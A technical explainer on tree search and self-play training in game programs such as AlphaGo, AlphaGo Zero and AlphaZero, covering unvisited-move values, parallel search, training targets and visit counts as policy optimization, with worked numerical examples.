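Giving unvisited moves a value of 0, which represents an even position on a scale from −1 to +1, makes the search too broad when the player to move is behind and too narrow when the player is ahead. If every visited move averages near −0.4, an unvisited move with a tiny prior scores higher than a well-explored one, so the search tries hundreds of moves before it looks any deeper. If the averages are near +0.4, then after 20 visits with c = 1.5, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.05 scores only 0.34, so the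 search passes over it for now, even if it is the best move.

In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave (2021) compared three settings of first-play urgency, the value given to unvisited moves, in Go. Programs with the same network played each other, with 400 games for each setting. A program that used a constant won 13% of its games against one that used the average result of the moves already tried when both had 32 network evaluations per move, and under 2% when both had 256. A program that used the best average found so far did better than the constant, but won only 38% of its games against the same opponent with 32 evaluations and 27% with 512.

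*Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), on an engine for a game in which players may put captured pieces back on the board, reports widespread confusion about the scale of these values. The AlphaZero papers described values between −1 and +1, but according to the engine's developers, the starting value of 0 for unvisited moves assumed a range from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss. When the developers treated unvisited moves as draws, the search explored far too much in bad positions, so they set the starting value to −1.

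More computing time does not remove the problem, as *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out, because a growing tree always has new positions at its edge with many unvisited moves. The paper lists the starting values that earlier programs gave such moves: a loss, the running average of the parent position, or that average minus an offset. Several of the programs' designers did not document their choice. *MiniZero* (2023), a software framework for comparing such programs, adds one imaginary loss to the average of the visited moves in board games. With visited moves at 0.6 and 0.5, the unvisited ones start at 1.1/3 = 0.37 instead of 0.55. For Atari video games, it uses the plain average to encourage exploration.

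### AlphaGo's four predictors

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's components in stages, each building on the one before.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Training took around three weeks on 50 GPUs.

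The 57.0% accuracy came from a large version of the network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds. AlphaGo played with a smaller version that predicted 55.4% of moves in 4.8 milliseconds. The slow version won 69% of games against the fast one when both chose moves without search, but only 5% when both were used inside AlphaGo's search with equal time. Its slightly better prior could not make up for the positions that the search no longer had time to examine. The match program still used the board's symmetry by evaluating each position in one randomly chosen orientation, so that the search averaged over the orientations.

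The team also fitted a fast policy for playing the rollouts. Like older programs, it adds up the weights of small patterns. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took just 2 microseconds to choose a move.

In the next stage, the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The opponents varied so that the network would not learn to beat only its latest self. After each game, with the result z equal to +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the parameters ρ changed by

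Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p_ρ(a|s) / ∂ρ

for each move a that the player had made. This raises the probability of every move in a won game and lowers it for every move in a lost one. Many good moves occur in lost games, but over more than a million games the good moves appear more often on the winning side. After a day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated humans. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind, with human games as its only teacher, had won 11%.

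The last stage produced the value network, which predicts the result of a game from a position. The team first trained it on the human games, but it generalised poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so a game of 200 moves supplies 200 examples, each nearly identical to the next. A large network can lower its error on these examples by memorising the games and who won them.

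The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and using only one position from each. For each game they drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The human-trained policy played the first U − 1 moves, the program played the next move completely at random, and the stronger self-play policy finished the game for both sides. They trained only on the position after the random move. The early moves made the positions varied, and because the same strong policy played everything afterwards, the game's result was a fair sample of that policy's value v_p. The error was now 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the network was memorising very little.

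At every stage of the game, one evaluation by the value network was more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation.

The AlphaGo Zero team later found another way to avoid the memorising. They trained a single network to predict both the human move and the result, and gave errors about the result only a hundredth of the usual weight. With every position of the KGS games in the data, the value error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 on the test set. Most of the training signal came from the moves, which differ from one position to the next and do not reveal the result.

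### What each component contributed

In the 2016 search, the policy network examined a position once, when the program added it to the tree. This happened after about 40 simulations had reached the position, which kept the slow networks from falling behind the fast rollouts. Until the network's answer arrived, a simple pattern-based policy supplied placeholder priors. The evaluation of a leaf combined the value network's estimate v with the result z of one rollout:

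V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z.

With λ = 0.5 and a value network estimate of +0.3, a leaf's evaluation is 0.65 if the rollout is won and −0.35 if it is lost. A single rollout therefore changes the evaluation a lot, but the search averages over many leaves.

The team tested the components by removing them and letting the resulting programs play each other, with five seconds per move on one machine. A program without the policy network used the placeholder priors throughout.

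| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

The best rival program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1,929. With its policy network, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier program, whether it evaluated leaves by rollouts alone or by the value network alone. The version that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against each of the other variants. The policy network added about 800 rating points to the full program, more than either rollouts or the value network did.

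Rollouts alone beat the value network alone in 61% of their games, although the value network evaluated single positions more accurately. A search averages many rollouts through the same move, which reduces their random errors. The network's errors do not average out in this way, because it gives nearly the same value each time it evaluates a position. Silver and colleagues say the two methods work well together because the value network approximates the results of strong play, while rollouts give the exact results of weak play. Their errors have different causes, so they partly cancel.

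The ratings are only approximate. With a 239-point advantage, the rollout version should win about 80% of its games against the value version, but it won 61%. The two versions also did differently against other opponents, such as Crazy Stone, which lost 98% of its games to the rollout version and 74% to the value version.

### The weaker policy as the better prior

AlphaGo's self-play policy network won four games in five against its human-trained one, but AlphaGo was stronger when the human-trained network supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training rewards the single best move.

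The PUCT formula makes the explanation plausible. Suppose the network underrates the best move in a position. With c = 1.5, a prior of 0.05 would give the unvisited move a bonus of 3.0 after 1,600 simulations, and the search will have tried it long before then. A prior of 0.001 would give it a bonus of only 0.06, and the search may not have tried it at all. A player without search loses nothing by putting nearly all its probability on one move if that move is usually right. A search needs the priors mainly to keep the right move among the candidates, because the simulations can rank them later. Rosin's advice to use weights flatter than the predictor's probabilities is consistent with this.

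AlphaGo's designers also flattened the human-trained policy by raising its probabilities to the power 0.67 and rescaling them to sum to 1. This would turn priors of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 into 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10. The paper does not report whether a similar, stronger flattening would have made the self-play policy work well in the search.

AlphaGo's value network, however, worked better when trained on games played by the stronger policy than on games played by the human-trained policy. The search needs an estimate of each position's value under good play, and the results of stronger players are closer to that value.

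### Removing the rollouts

AlphaGo Zero evaluates each leaf with one pass through a single network, which returns both the priors and the value. It plays no rollouts. It also adds every leaf to the tree immediately, so it needs neither the threshold of 40 simulations nor the placeholder policy.

A small calculation shows why a good value network makes rollouts unnecessary. Suppose the network's estimate and the rollout average have independent errors, each with variance 1. An equal mix then has a variance of 0.5. Now suppose the network improves until its variance is a quarter of that of the rollouts, and rescale the two variances to 1 and 4. The equal mix has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the network alone. The best mix gives the rollouts a weight of 0.2 and lowers the variance only from 1 to 0.8, and every rollout takes computing time.

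The value network improved a great deal between 2016 and 2017. For the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the team trained it on fast games that AlphaGo had played, instead of games the policy network had played without search. AlphaGo Zero was trained on games in which a full search chose every move. It also had a better architecture. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games to separate the effects of the architectural changes. Residual layers, which add each block's input to its output and so make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The merged network predicted moves slightly less well but evaluated positions better, and it needed less computation than two networks.

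Another reason to drop the rollouts was that the rollout policy relied on patterns and rules people had written for Go, and the team wanted a program that used only the rules of the game.

The effect of removing the rollouts on playing strength remains unclear. The closest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same architecture and training algorithm but kept the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but Master also used handcrafted input features and began its training on human games, so the match does not isolate the effect of the rollouts.

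### Searching in parallel

When neural networks evaluate the positions, they take up most of a search's computing time. A GPU works efficiently only when it processes many positions at once. In Cazenave's measurements, a GPU evaluated 38 positions per second one at a time and 995 per second in batches of 32. To get this 26-fold speedup, a program must choose 32 leaves before evaluating any of them.

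The older ways of running a search in parallel do not help when a network replaces random rollouts. One method starts several rollouts from the same leaf, but a network returns the same value each time. Another runs several independent searches from the root and combines their visit counts, but without random rollouts to make them differ, searches with the same network and selection rule grow almost the same tree. The remaining option is to send many threads through one shared tree. This is also difficult because, as *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) explains, UCT and PUCT are deterministic, so threads that start before any result has come back mostly follow the same path.

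The usual remedy is virtual loss. When an AlphaGo thread passes through a move, it records three lost games there. Until the real result arrives, the move looks worse than it is, so other threads tend to choose different moves. The thread then replaces the three losses with the real result.

In the position from the table, the first thread selects B. Three virtual losses raise B's visits from 6 to 9 and lower its average from 0.50 to 0.33, so its score falls from 1.12 to 0.80. A's score is now 0.77, so the second thread also selects B. After three more losses B's score is 0.63, and the third thread selects A. If no results arrive, the next four threads alternate between B and A, and the eighth selects C. A sequential search with the same averages would not have selected C until about the 160th visit. Virtual loss therefore spreads the threads, but it also sends some of them to moves that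 don't yet merit a visit.

Chaslot and colleagues described virtual loss in 2008, though nobody seems to know who invented it. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) reports that Coulom, whom earlier work had linked to a version of the technique, denied inventing it. In problems without wins and losses, programmers must define what counts as a loss. A 2020 paper on single-agent optimization makes the virtual loss proportional to the size of the move's current average.

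Parallel search initially strengthened AlphaGo considerably. On a machine with eight GPUs and two seconds per move, its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. With 40 threads but only one GPU, it was 2,181. A distributed version reached 3,140 with 176 GPUs and 3,168 with 280. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions in batches of eight, and each search thread waited for its result.

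Cazenave showed how much weaker a batched search can be than a sequential one. His program keeps the network's evaluations separate from the tree's statistics. It uses a temporary copy of the tree to predict which positions the search will need, evaluates them in a batch, and then runs the sequential search until it reaches a position that hasn't been evaluated. Using virtual loss and eight batches of up to 32 positions, the program won at most 21% of its games against a sequential search with 64 evaluations. It had evaluated about three times as many positions as its opponent, but its search never reached most of them.

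He proposed the virtual mean to replace virtual loss. A thread still adds visits to the move, but uses the move's current average as the imaginary result, so the average stays the same and only the exploration bonus shrinks. With 32 batches, the search used about 612 of some 850 evaluations, compared with 158 of about 900 with virtual loss. Its winning rate against the same sequential opponent rose from 79% to 97%. Against an opponent with 512 evaluations, the program won 63% with the virtual mean and 30% with virtual loss. These results come from one network and fairly small searches, and virtual loss may do less harm when a move already has thousands of real visits.

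Theory supports the direction of this change. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found two conditions that a parallel search must meet for its extra regret over a sequential search to vanish as the number of simulations grows. The visit count in the selection rule must include simulations that are still running, and the average result must equal, in expectation, the one a sequential search would have at that point. If a method breaks either condition, its extra regret never vanishes on at least one problem. None of the methods they examined met the condition on averages, and only WU-UCT met the condition on visit counts, by counting unfinished simulations as visits without inventing results for them. Their own method, which tries to keep the averages close to the sequential ones, beat four others on 11 of 15 Atari games. The analysis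 covers UCT with simulated play, but not PUCT with a network.

Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object to both virtual loss and virtual mean. Both methods require each thread to know what the others have just chosen, so threads that run in step on a GPU have to make their selections one after another. When two threads still reach the same leaf, the search counts one evaluation twice, as if the second were new information.

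Their method replaces the deterministic rule with random sampling. At every position it turns the priors and current averages into move probabilities, and many threads sample independently from a slightly flattened version of these so that fewer of them choose the same move. The program then weights each path to correct for the flattening, merges duplicates, and adds only the effective number of remaining paths to the visit count. For example, four different paths with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3.3 visits. In chess, 9×9 and 19×19 Go and a smaller form of chess, the method played as well as or better than virtual loss and virtual mean with the same number of threads and simulations, and its running time grew much less with the number of threads. However, the timing comparison used versions of the older methods that run all threads in step on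 a GPU, which suits them badly, whereas AlphaGo's own search ran its threads independently on ordinary processors.

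## Training the network on the results of its own searches

The networks in the 2016 AlphaGo learned from human games and from self-play games without search, and the search used them only after their training had ended. AlphaGo Zero instead plays against itself with a full search at every move, and its network learns to predict the visit counts of those searches and the winner of each game. As its predictions improve, the network gives later searches better priors and evaluations, and those searches produce better training examples.

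### Policy iteration

This scheme is a form of policy iteration, Ronald Howard's 1960 method for solving decision problems. The first step, policy evaluation, calculates the value of every position under the current policy. The second, policy improvement, builds a new policy that plays the move with the best of these values in every position. The new policy has its own values, so the two steps repeat.

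The earlier choice between moves A and B, where A has one hidden refutation, takes two rounds of evaluation and improvement to get right. Under uniformly random play, A has a value of +0.8 and B a value of 0, so the first improvement step picks A at the root. That step also changes later moves, so the opponent now answers A with the refutation and the player finds the winning move after B. The second evaluation therefore gives −1 for A and +1 for B, and the second improvement step switches to B.

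In a game of limited length, repeating the two steps always leads to perfect play. After one round, the policy plays correctly in every position where all moves end the game. The next evaluation gives those positions their true values, so after two rounds the policy also plays correctly one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

Go has too many positions to improve and evaluate a policy at every one, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps. It replaces a table of positions with a neural network, with parameters θ, that outputs move probabilities p and a value v. It improves and evaluates the policy only at positions that arise in its own games. To improve the policy, it runs a tree search instead of looking one move ahead. To evaluate the policy, it plays a game in which the search chooses every move, and uses the winner as a single sample of the expected result. The network is then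 trained to match the search's move probabilities and the game's winner, which Silver and colleagues describe as projecting these results back into the network.

The approximations remove the guarantee of perfect play. The network may fit its examples badly, self-play may never reach the positions that matter, and the result of one game is a poor estimate of the average result. The method also assumes that the search policy is better than the network's own, which is not always true.

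### The self-play loop

Training starts from random parameters, so the first priors and values are meaningless. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Search. In each position s of a self-play game, it runs 1,600 simulations with the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. Move. It turns the visit counts at the root into the search policy π and draws its move from π. It keeps the part of the tree below that move for the next search.
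3. Score. The game ends when both players pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Store. For every position in the game, the program saves s, π and z, where z is +1 if the player to move in s went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Fit. It adjusts θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z, and returns to step 1 with a better network.

Some of DeepMind's machines played games while others trained the network. In three days the program played 4.9 million games and the network went through 700,000 training steps, each on a batch of 2,048 positions.

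The search policy gives each move a share of the visits,

π(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ),

where τ is a temperature. Suppose a search of 1,600 simulations visits three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times. At τ = 1 the search policy is simply the proportion of visits: 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the first move's share to 0.94, and as τ approaches 0 the most-visited move gets all the probability.

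The number of simulations per move must balance the quality of the training examples against their quantity. Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess program on a single machine with eight GPUs. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* explains that searches with few simulations mostly repeat the move the network already rated highest and so teach it little, while searches with very many produce too few examples. Braun's program began with 300 visits per move and rose to 800. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, which took 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its 4.9 million games amount to 12 years of search on one machine.

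The loop can start from nothing because the rules score finished games correctly, however badly both sides have played. Positions near the end of a game are therefore the easiest to learn. Once the network evaluates them well, searches that begin a few moves earlier can use its evaluations. Plaat (2020) adds in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that self-play orders the lessons from easy to hard, since the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little from the results. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was fighting over territory and influence. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people study in their first lessons, only much later in training.

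### The loss for one position

Gradient descent lowers a single number, the loss, that adds the errors of both outputs:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, with c = 0.0001, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. The first two terms have equal weight, which Silver and colleagues consider reasonable because results run only from −1 to +1.

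The table works out the second term for the search above, with network probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

| Move | Visits | Search policy π | Network p | −log p | π × −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| B | 300 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 100 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.12 |

The policy loss is the sum of the last column, about 0.96. Its minimum is 0.70, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the search policy exactly, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.26. The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to a score is p − π. The slope is −0.35 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.09 for C, so training pushes A's score up and the other two down. The network gave B the highest probability before the search, but after enough steps like this one it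 will give A the highest probability without searching.

If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player to move won, the value loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v. If the player lost, the value loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v.

### Keeping the games varied

If both players always chose the most-visited move, they would play nearly the same game every time, and the network would learn about very few positions. AlphaGo Zero therefore plays the first 30 moves of each game at temperature τ = 1, choosing moves in proportion to their visits. If the most-visited move had 75% of the visits each time, only about one game in 5,600 would follow it through all 30 moves. From move 31 the temperature is close to 0, and the program plays the most-visited move. Random choices late in a game would mostly add blunders that change the winner. Silver and colleagues define the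 stored search policy using the same temperature, so on a literal reading the targets for later positions put all the probability on one move.

Temperature varies the play only among moves that the search has visited. It does not help with a good move that the network considers hopeless. A move with a tiny prior gets no visits, its target is then 0, training lowers the prior further, and the next search is even less likely to try it. To break this circle, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root:

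P(s,a) = 0.75 · p_a + 0.25 · η_a.

The program draws the numbers η_a, which add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities. Its parameter of 0.03 is so low that a few random moves receive most of the noise and the rest almost none. If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives η = 0.20, its prior becomes 0.051, which is high enough for a search of 1,600 simulations to try it. If the move turns out to be bad, its average value falls and the search turns to other moves. The drawback is that the visits caused by the noise also enter the training target.

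Braun varied the games differently. About half began after a short random opening. The rest began from archived self-play positions with interesting alternatives, and the program then took a branch it had not played before.

### Forgetting and moving targets

A network that trains only on its newest games may lose skills that those games no longer exercise. For example, it might learn a second style that beats its first, then a third that beats the second but loses to the first. Training can then go in circles. Earlier researchers had reported this kind of oscillation and forgetting in self-play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a moving target, in which the network fits examples that its own imperfect predictions helped to produce, so early errors can corrupt all the later data.

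As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero's trainer draws its positions at random from the last 500,000 games. Each network generates 25,000 games before the next iteration, so this window covers about 20 iterations, and one bad batch makes up only 5% of the games. A larger window is not always better, because old games contain weak play. Braun's program therefore started with a window of 600,000 positions, so that new games quickly displaced the nearly random early ones, and then expanded it towards 20 million positions for variety.

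The other safeguard is a test that a new network has to pass before it generates any data. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with 1,600 simulations per move and no random choice of moves. It replaces the best network only if it wins more than 55% of the games. Silver and colleagues chose this margin to avoid selecting on noise alone. A network exactly as strong as the old one would win more than 220 of 400 games only about 2% of the time. The test also delays real progress, since a network 35 Elo points stronger has an expected score of 55% and fails about half the time. Testing 700 networks takes 280,000 games, about 6% as many as the three-day run played for training.

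AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations that others had reported. Silver and colleagues did not remove the safeguards one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. AlphaZero later dropped the test that a new network had to pass before replacing the current one, and it still learned well, which suggests that at least this safeguard was unnecessary.

### The result of a game as a value target

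The search produces a separate policy target for each position, but the game's result z is the value target for every position in the game. If a player is winning for 150 moves and then blunders and loses, the program stores all 150 positions as losses for that player. Even without blunders, a single result depends heavily on chance. If the player to move wins 60% of games from some position, the best prediction is v = 0.2, which still has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 1.44 = 0.96. The network can only learn the 0.2 by averaging over many similar positions from different games.

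Several settings make this averaging work. AlphaGo Zero draws each batch of 2,048 positions at random from 500,000 games, so a batch contains on average only about four pairs from the same game, whereas the 2016 team had to discard all but one position per game to stop its value network from memorising results. AlphaGo Zero also trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each board. Greedy play after move 30 reduces accidental blunders late in the game. Resigning saves computing time but can produce false labels, so the program still plays 10% of its games to the end and sets the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations give up a game the player would have won.

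An alternative is to replace the result with an estimate. Braun mixes a small share of the search's own evaluation of the position into the target. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, go further and use neither results nor tree search. Their target for a position is the best value one move ahead,

y(s) = max over legal moves a of −V(s_a),

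where V is the current network and the rules supply the value when a move ends the game. An accidental blunder in the game does not affect this target, because it depends on the best move available and not on the move that the program played. The drawback is that errors in V enter the targets directly, and such methods have a reputation for instability.

Boige and colleagues compared their method with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where solvers can supply the true value of every position. Both methods used the same amount of training data. Theirs did not diverge in any of 20 runs, and it learned more accurate values than AlphaZero with any budget from 32 to 512 simulations per move. Their program looks only one move ahead. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, it averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move.

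The two methods also chose their training moves differently, so the target may not explain the whole difference. In the larger games, Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-move program lost to a search-based opponent that ran 200 simulations per move, but adding the program's value function to that opponent made it stronger. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values. They did not test chess or full-sized Go.

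### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaGo Zero was built for Go, and some of its settings depend on the game's symmetry and lack of draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues simplified the loop to work for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in December 2018.

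| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Value target z | win or loss | win, draw (0) or loss |
| Board symmetries | eight versions of each training position, random orientation in the search | not used |
| Network that plays the training games | best so far, after a 400-game test | always the latest |
| Simulations per training move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
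| Noise parameter | 0.03 | 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi, 0.03 in Go |

AlphaZero estimates the expected result, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. The difference matters in chess, where a safe draw is worth more than a line that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses. But a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have an expected value of 0. Braun's network therefore predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, and the search uses the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss.

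The noise parameter is smaller for games that typically have more legal moves, which keeps the noise concentrated on a handful of moves in each game. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the noise and the learning-rate schedule. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used search constants tuned automatically for Go.

Games also need a length limit. AlphaZero stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws, which can mislabel a won position. Braun's program instead runs one last full search on the unfinished position and uses its evaluation as the target.

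Without the test, a weaker network can start producing training games at once. This did not noticeably harm AlphaZero, and Silver and colleagues report similar strength in all their independent runs. Other groups found the method harder to reproduce. Plaat writes that they needed much tuning and that the reasons for many published hyperparameter values remain unclear. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) did reproduce it, however, with an independent open-source version that won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

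### Expert Iteration and earlier work

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes Expert Iteration, a method very similar to DeepMind's. It was posted in May 2017, before DeepMind announced its program on 18 October in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). In Expert Iteration, a tree search acts as the expert and finds good moves. A neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate the search and generalises its choices to new positions. The network's policy then guides the next search.

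In Expert Iteration, the apprentice plays the training games without search, and the expert searches only one position from each game. The positions are therefore nearly independent, and each game takes little compute. In AlphaGo Zero, search chooses every move, so each game yields a policy target at every position, and its result reflects the stronger play that search produces.

Anthony and colleagues tested their method on 9×9 Hex. They trained the apprentice either on the single move the expert chose or on the expert's distribution of visits across moves. Training on the visit distribution produced a player about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, a single-move target penalises the network heavily for choosing the move the expert didn't choose, while the visit distribution reflects how little the choice matters.

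They also trained a network with REINFORCE, the rule that AlphaGo used in its self-play stage, which raises the probability of every move in a won game. Expert Iteration produced stronger players. With REINFORCE, the network has to discover good moves through its own random play while also learning to generalise them. In Expert Iteration, a search finds the good moves and the network learns to generalise them. The search also assesses each position individually, so a poor move is not reinforced just because the game was won.

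The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had dominated computer Hex tournaments, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex relied on hand-written theorem-proving methods for Hex, whereas Expert Iteration started with only the rules.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that both halves of the training have precedents. In 2003, Lagoudakis and Parr improved a policy by playing many rollouts after each possible action, labeling the action with the best average as correct and the others as wrong, and training a classifier on these labels. The classifier then chose the actions in the next rollouts. A later method of this family also trained a value function on the results of shortened rollouts, and it outperformed earlier methods in the video game Tetris. It used weighted sums of handcrafted features instead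 of a deep network, and rollouts instead of a tree search.

In 2014, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to play Atari video games on the results of Monte Carlo tree search. The network never guided the search, so training it did not improve the search, and repeating the process would not have helped. For the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, the developers did repeat a cycle of self-play and value-network training several times, but the policy network was still first trained on human games.

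## When search output is better than the network's own policy

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train their networks to imitate visit counts, which helps only if the search policy is better than the network's own. Let P(a) be the prior of move a in some position, and q(a) the expected result of playing a and then following the current policy. A policy π improves on the prior in that position if

Σ_a π(a) q(a) ≥ Σ_a P(a) q(a).

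If this holds in every position, then by the argument behind policy iteration, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from any starting point. But PUCT is a rule for dividing simulations among moves, and a move's share of the visits depends on its prior and the exploration constant as well as its results, so it is not obvious that these shares make a good policy.

### Visit counts as a compromise between results and priors

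Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares in a position approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ_N · Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)).

The first sum is the value of y according to the search's own averages. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two policies. It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y withdraws all probability from a move with a positive prior. For N simulations through a position with K legal moves, the weight of this penalty is

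λ_N = c√N / (K + N),

where c is PUCT's exploration constant. The weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the prior dominates a short search and the averages dominate a long one.

At the best y, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/y(a) to equal the same number α for every move, which gives the solution

y(a) = λ_N P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

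with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Now put the visit share (1 + N(a))/(K + N) in place of y(a), counting one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The expression Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/y(a) then becomes the PUCT score. The search always simulates the move with the highest score, and the extra visit lowers that score relative to the others. The scores level out, and when they are all equal, the visit shares equal the solution.

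The table gives the solution for the earlier position, with averages of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35, priors of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and again c = 1.5. The averages stay fixed as the number of simulations grows.

| Simulations | λ_N | A | B | C | Value by the search's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (prior) | – | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.523 |
| 20 | 0.292 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.534 |
| 800 | 0.053 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.570 |
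| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.597 |

After 20 simulations, the visit shares, including the extra visits, are 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13. B is far below its target of 0.58, and PUCT simulates it next.

The last column can never fall below the prior's value. If y equals the prior, the penalty is zero and the objective is the prior's value, so the maximum is at least that high. Since the penalty is never negative, the solution's value is at least that high too. This is why imitating a search should help, provided that two conditions hold. The averages have to be roughly right, because a value network that misjudges a position shifts the solution toward the wrong moves. The visit shares also have to be close to the solution. Grill and colleagues proved that, if the solution stays fixed during the search, no move's share is off by more than (K − 1)/(K + N). For the 362 legal moves of an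 empty Go board, counting the pass, this bound is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations but 0.96 after 16, which is almost no guarantee.

### Replacing the visit counts with the exact solution

Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts are a poor target in short searches. When the search finds a strong new line, the average values change at once, but the visit shares need many more simulations to reflect it. The shares are also coarse when there are few simulations, since five simulations can produce only multiples of 20%. And a move without visits has a share of zero, however good it is.

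"Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization" tests the exact solution to the optimization problem that AlphaZero's search approximates. The tests use MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model instead of known rules. The variant uses the exact solution to choose the move to play, to sample moves inside the tree, and as the training target. It was trained on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, with between 5 and 50 simulations per move, and results were averaged over eight runs. With 5 simulations, the variant learned much faster than MuZero and reached a higher score. From about 24 simulations on, the variant kept only a small lead.

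Each change was also tested separately. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the training target. With 50, the new target made no noticeable difference, and most of the gain came from sampling inside the tree, where positions far from the root still receive few visits. The variant also did better with few simulations on a simulated running robot with 30 possible actions. These tests used a scaled-down MuZero and included no board games. The settings had been tuned for the original MuZero, which should favour the baseline.

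### Two simulations and three moves

*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives a small example of how a short search can make a policy worse. A position has three moves with true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling moves from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations visits the two moves with the highest priors and finds that both are worth 0. Its visit counts of 1, 1 and 0 form a policy that scores 0.

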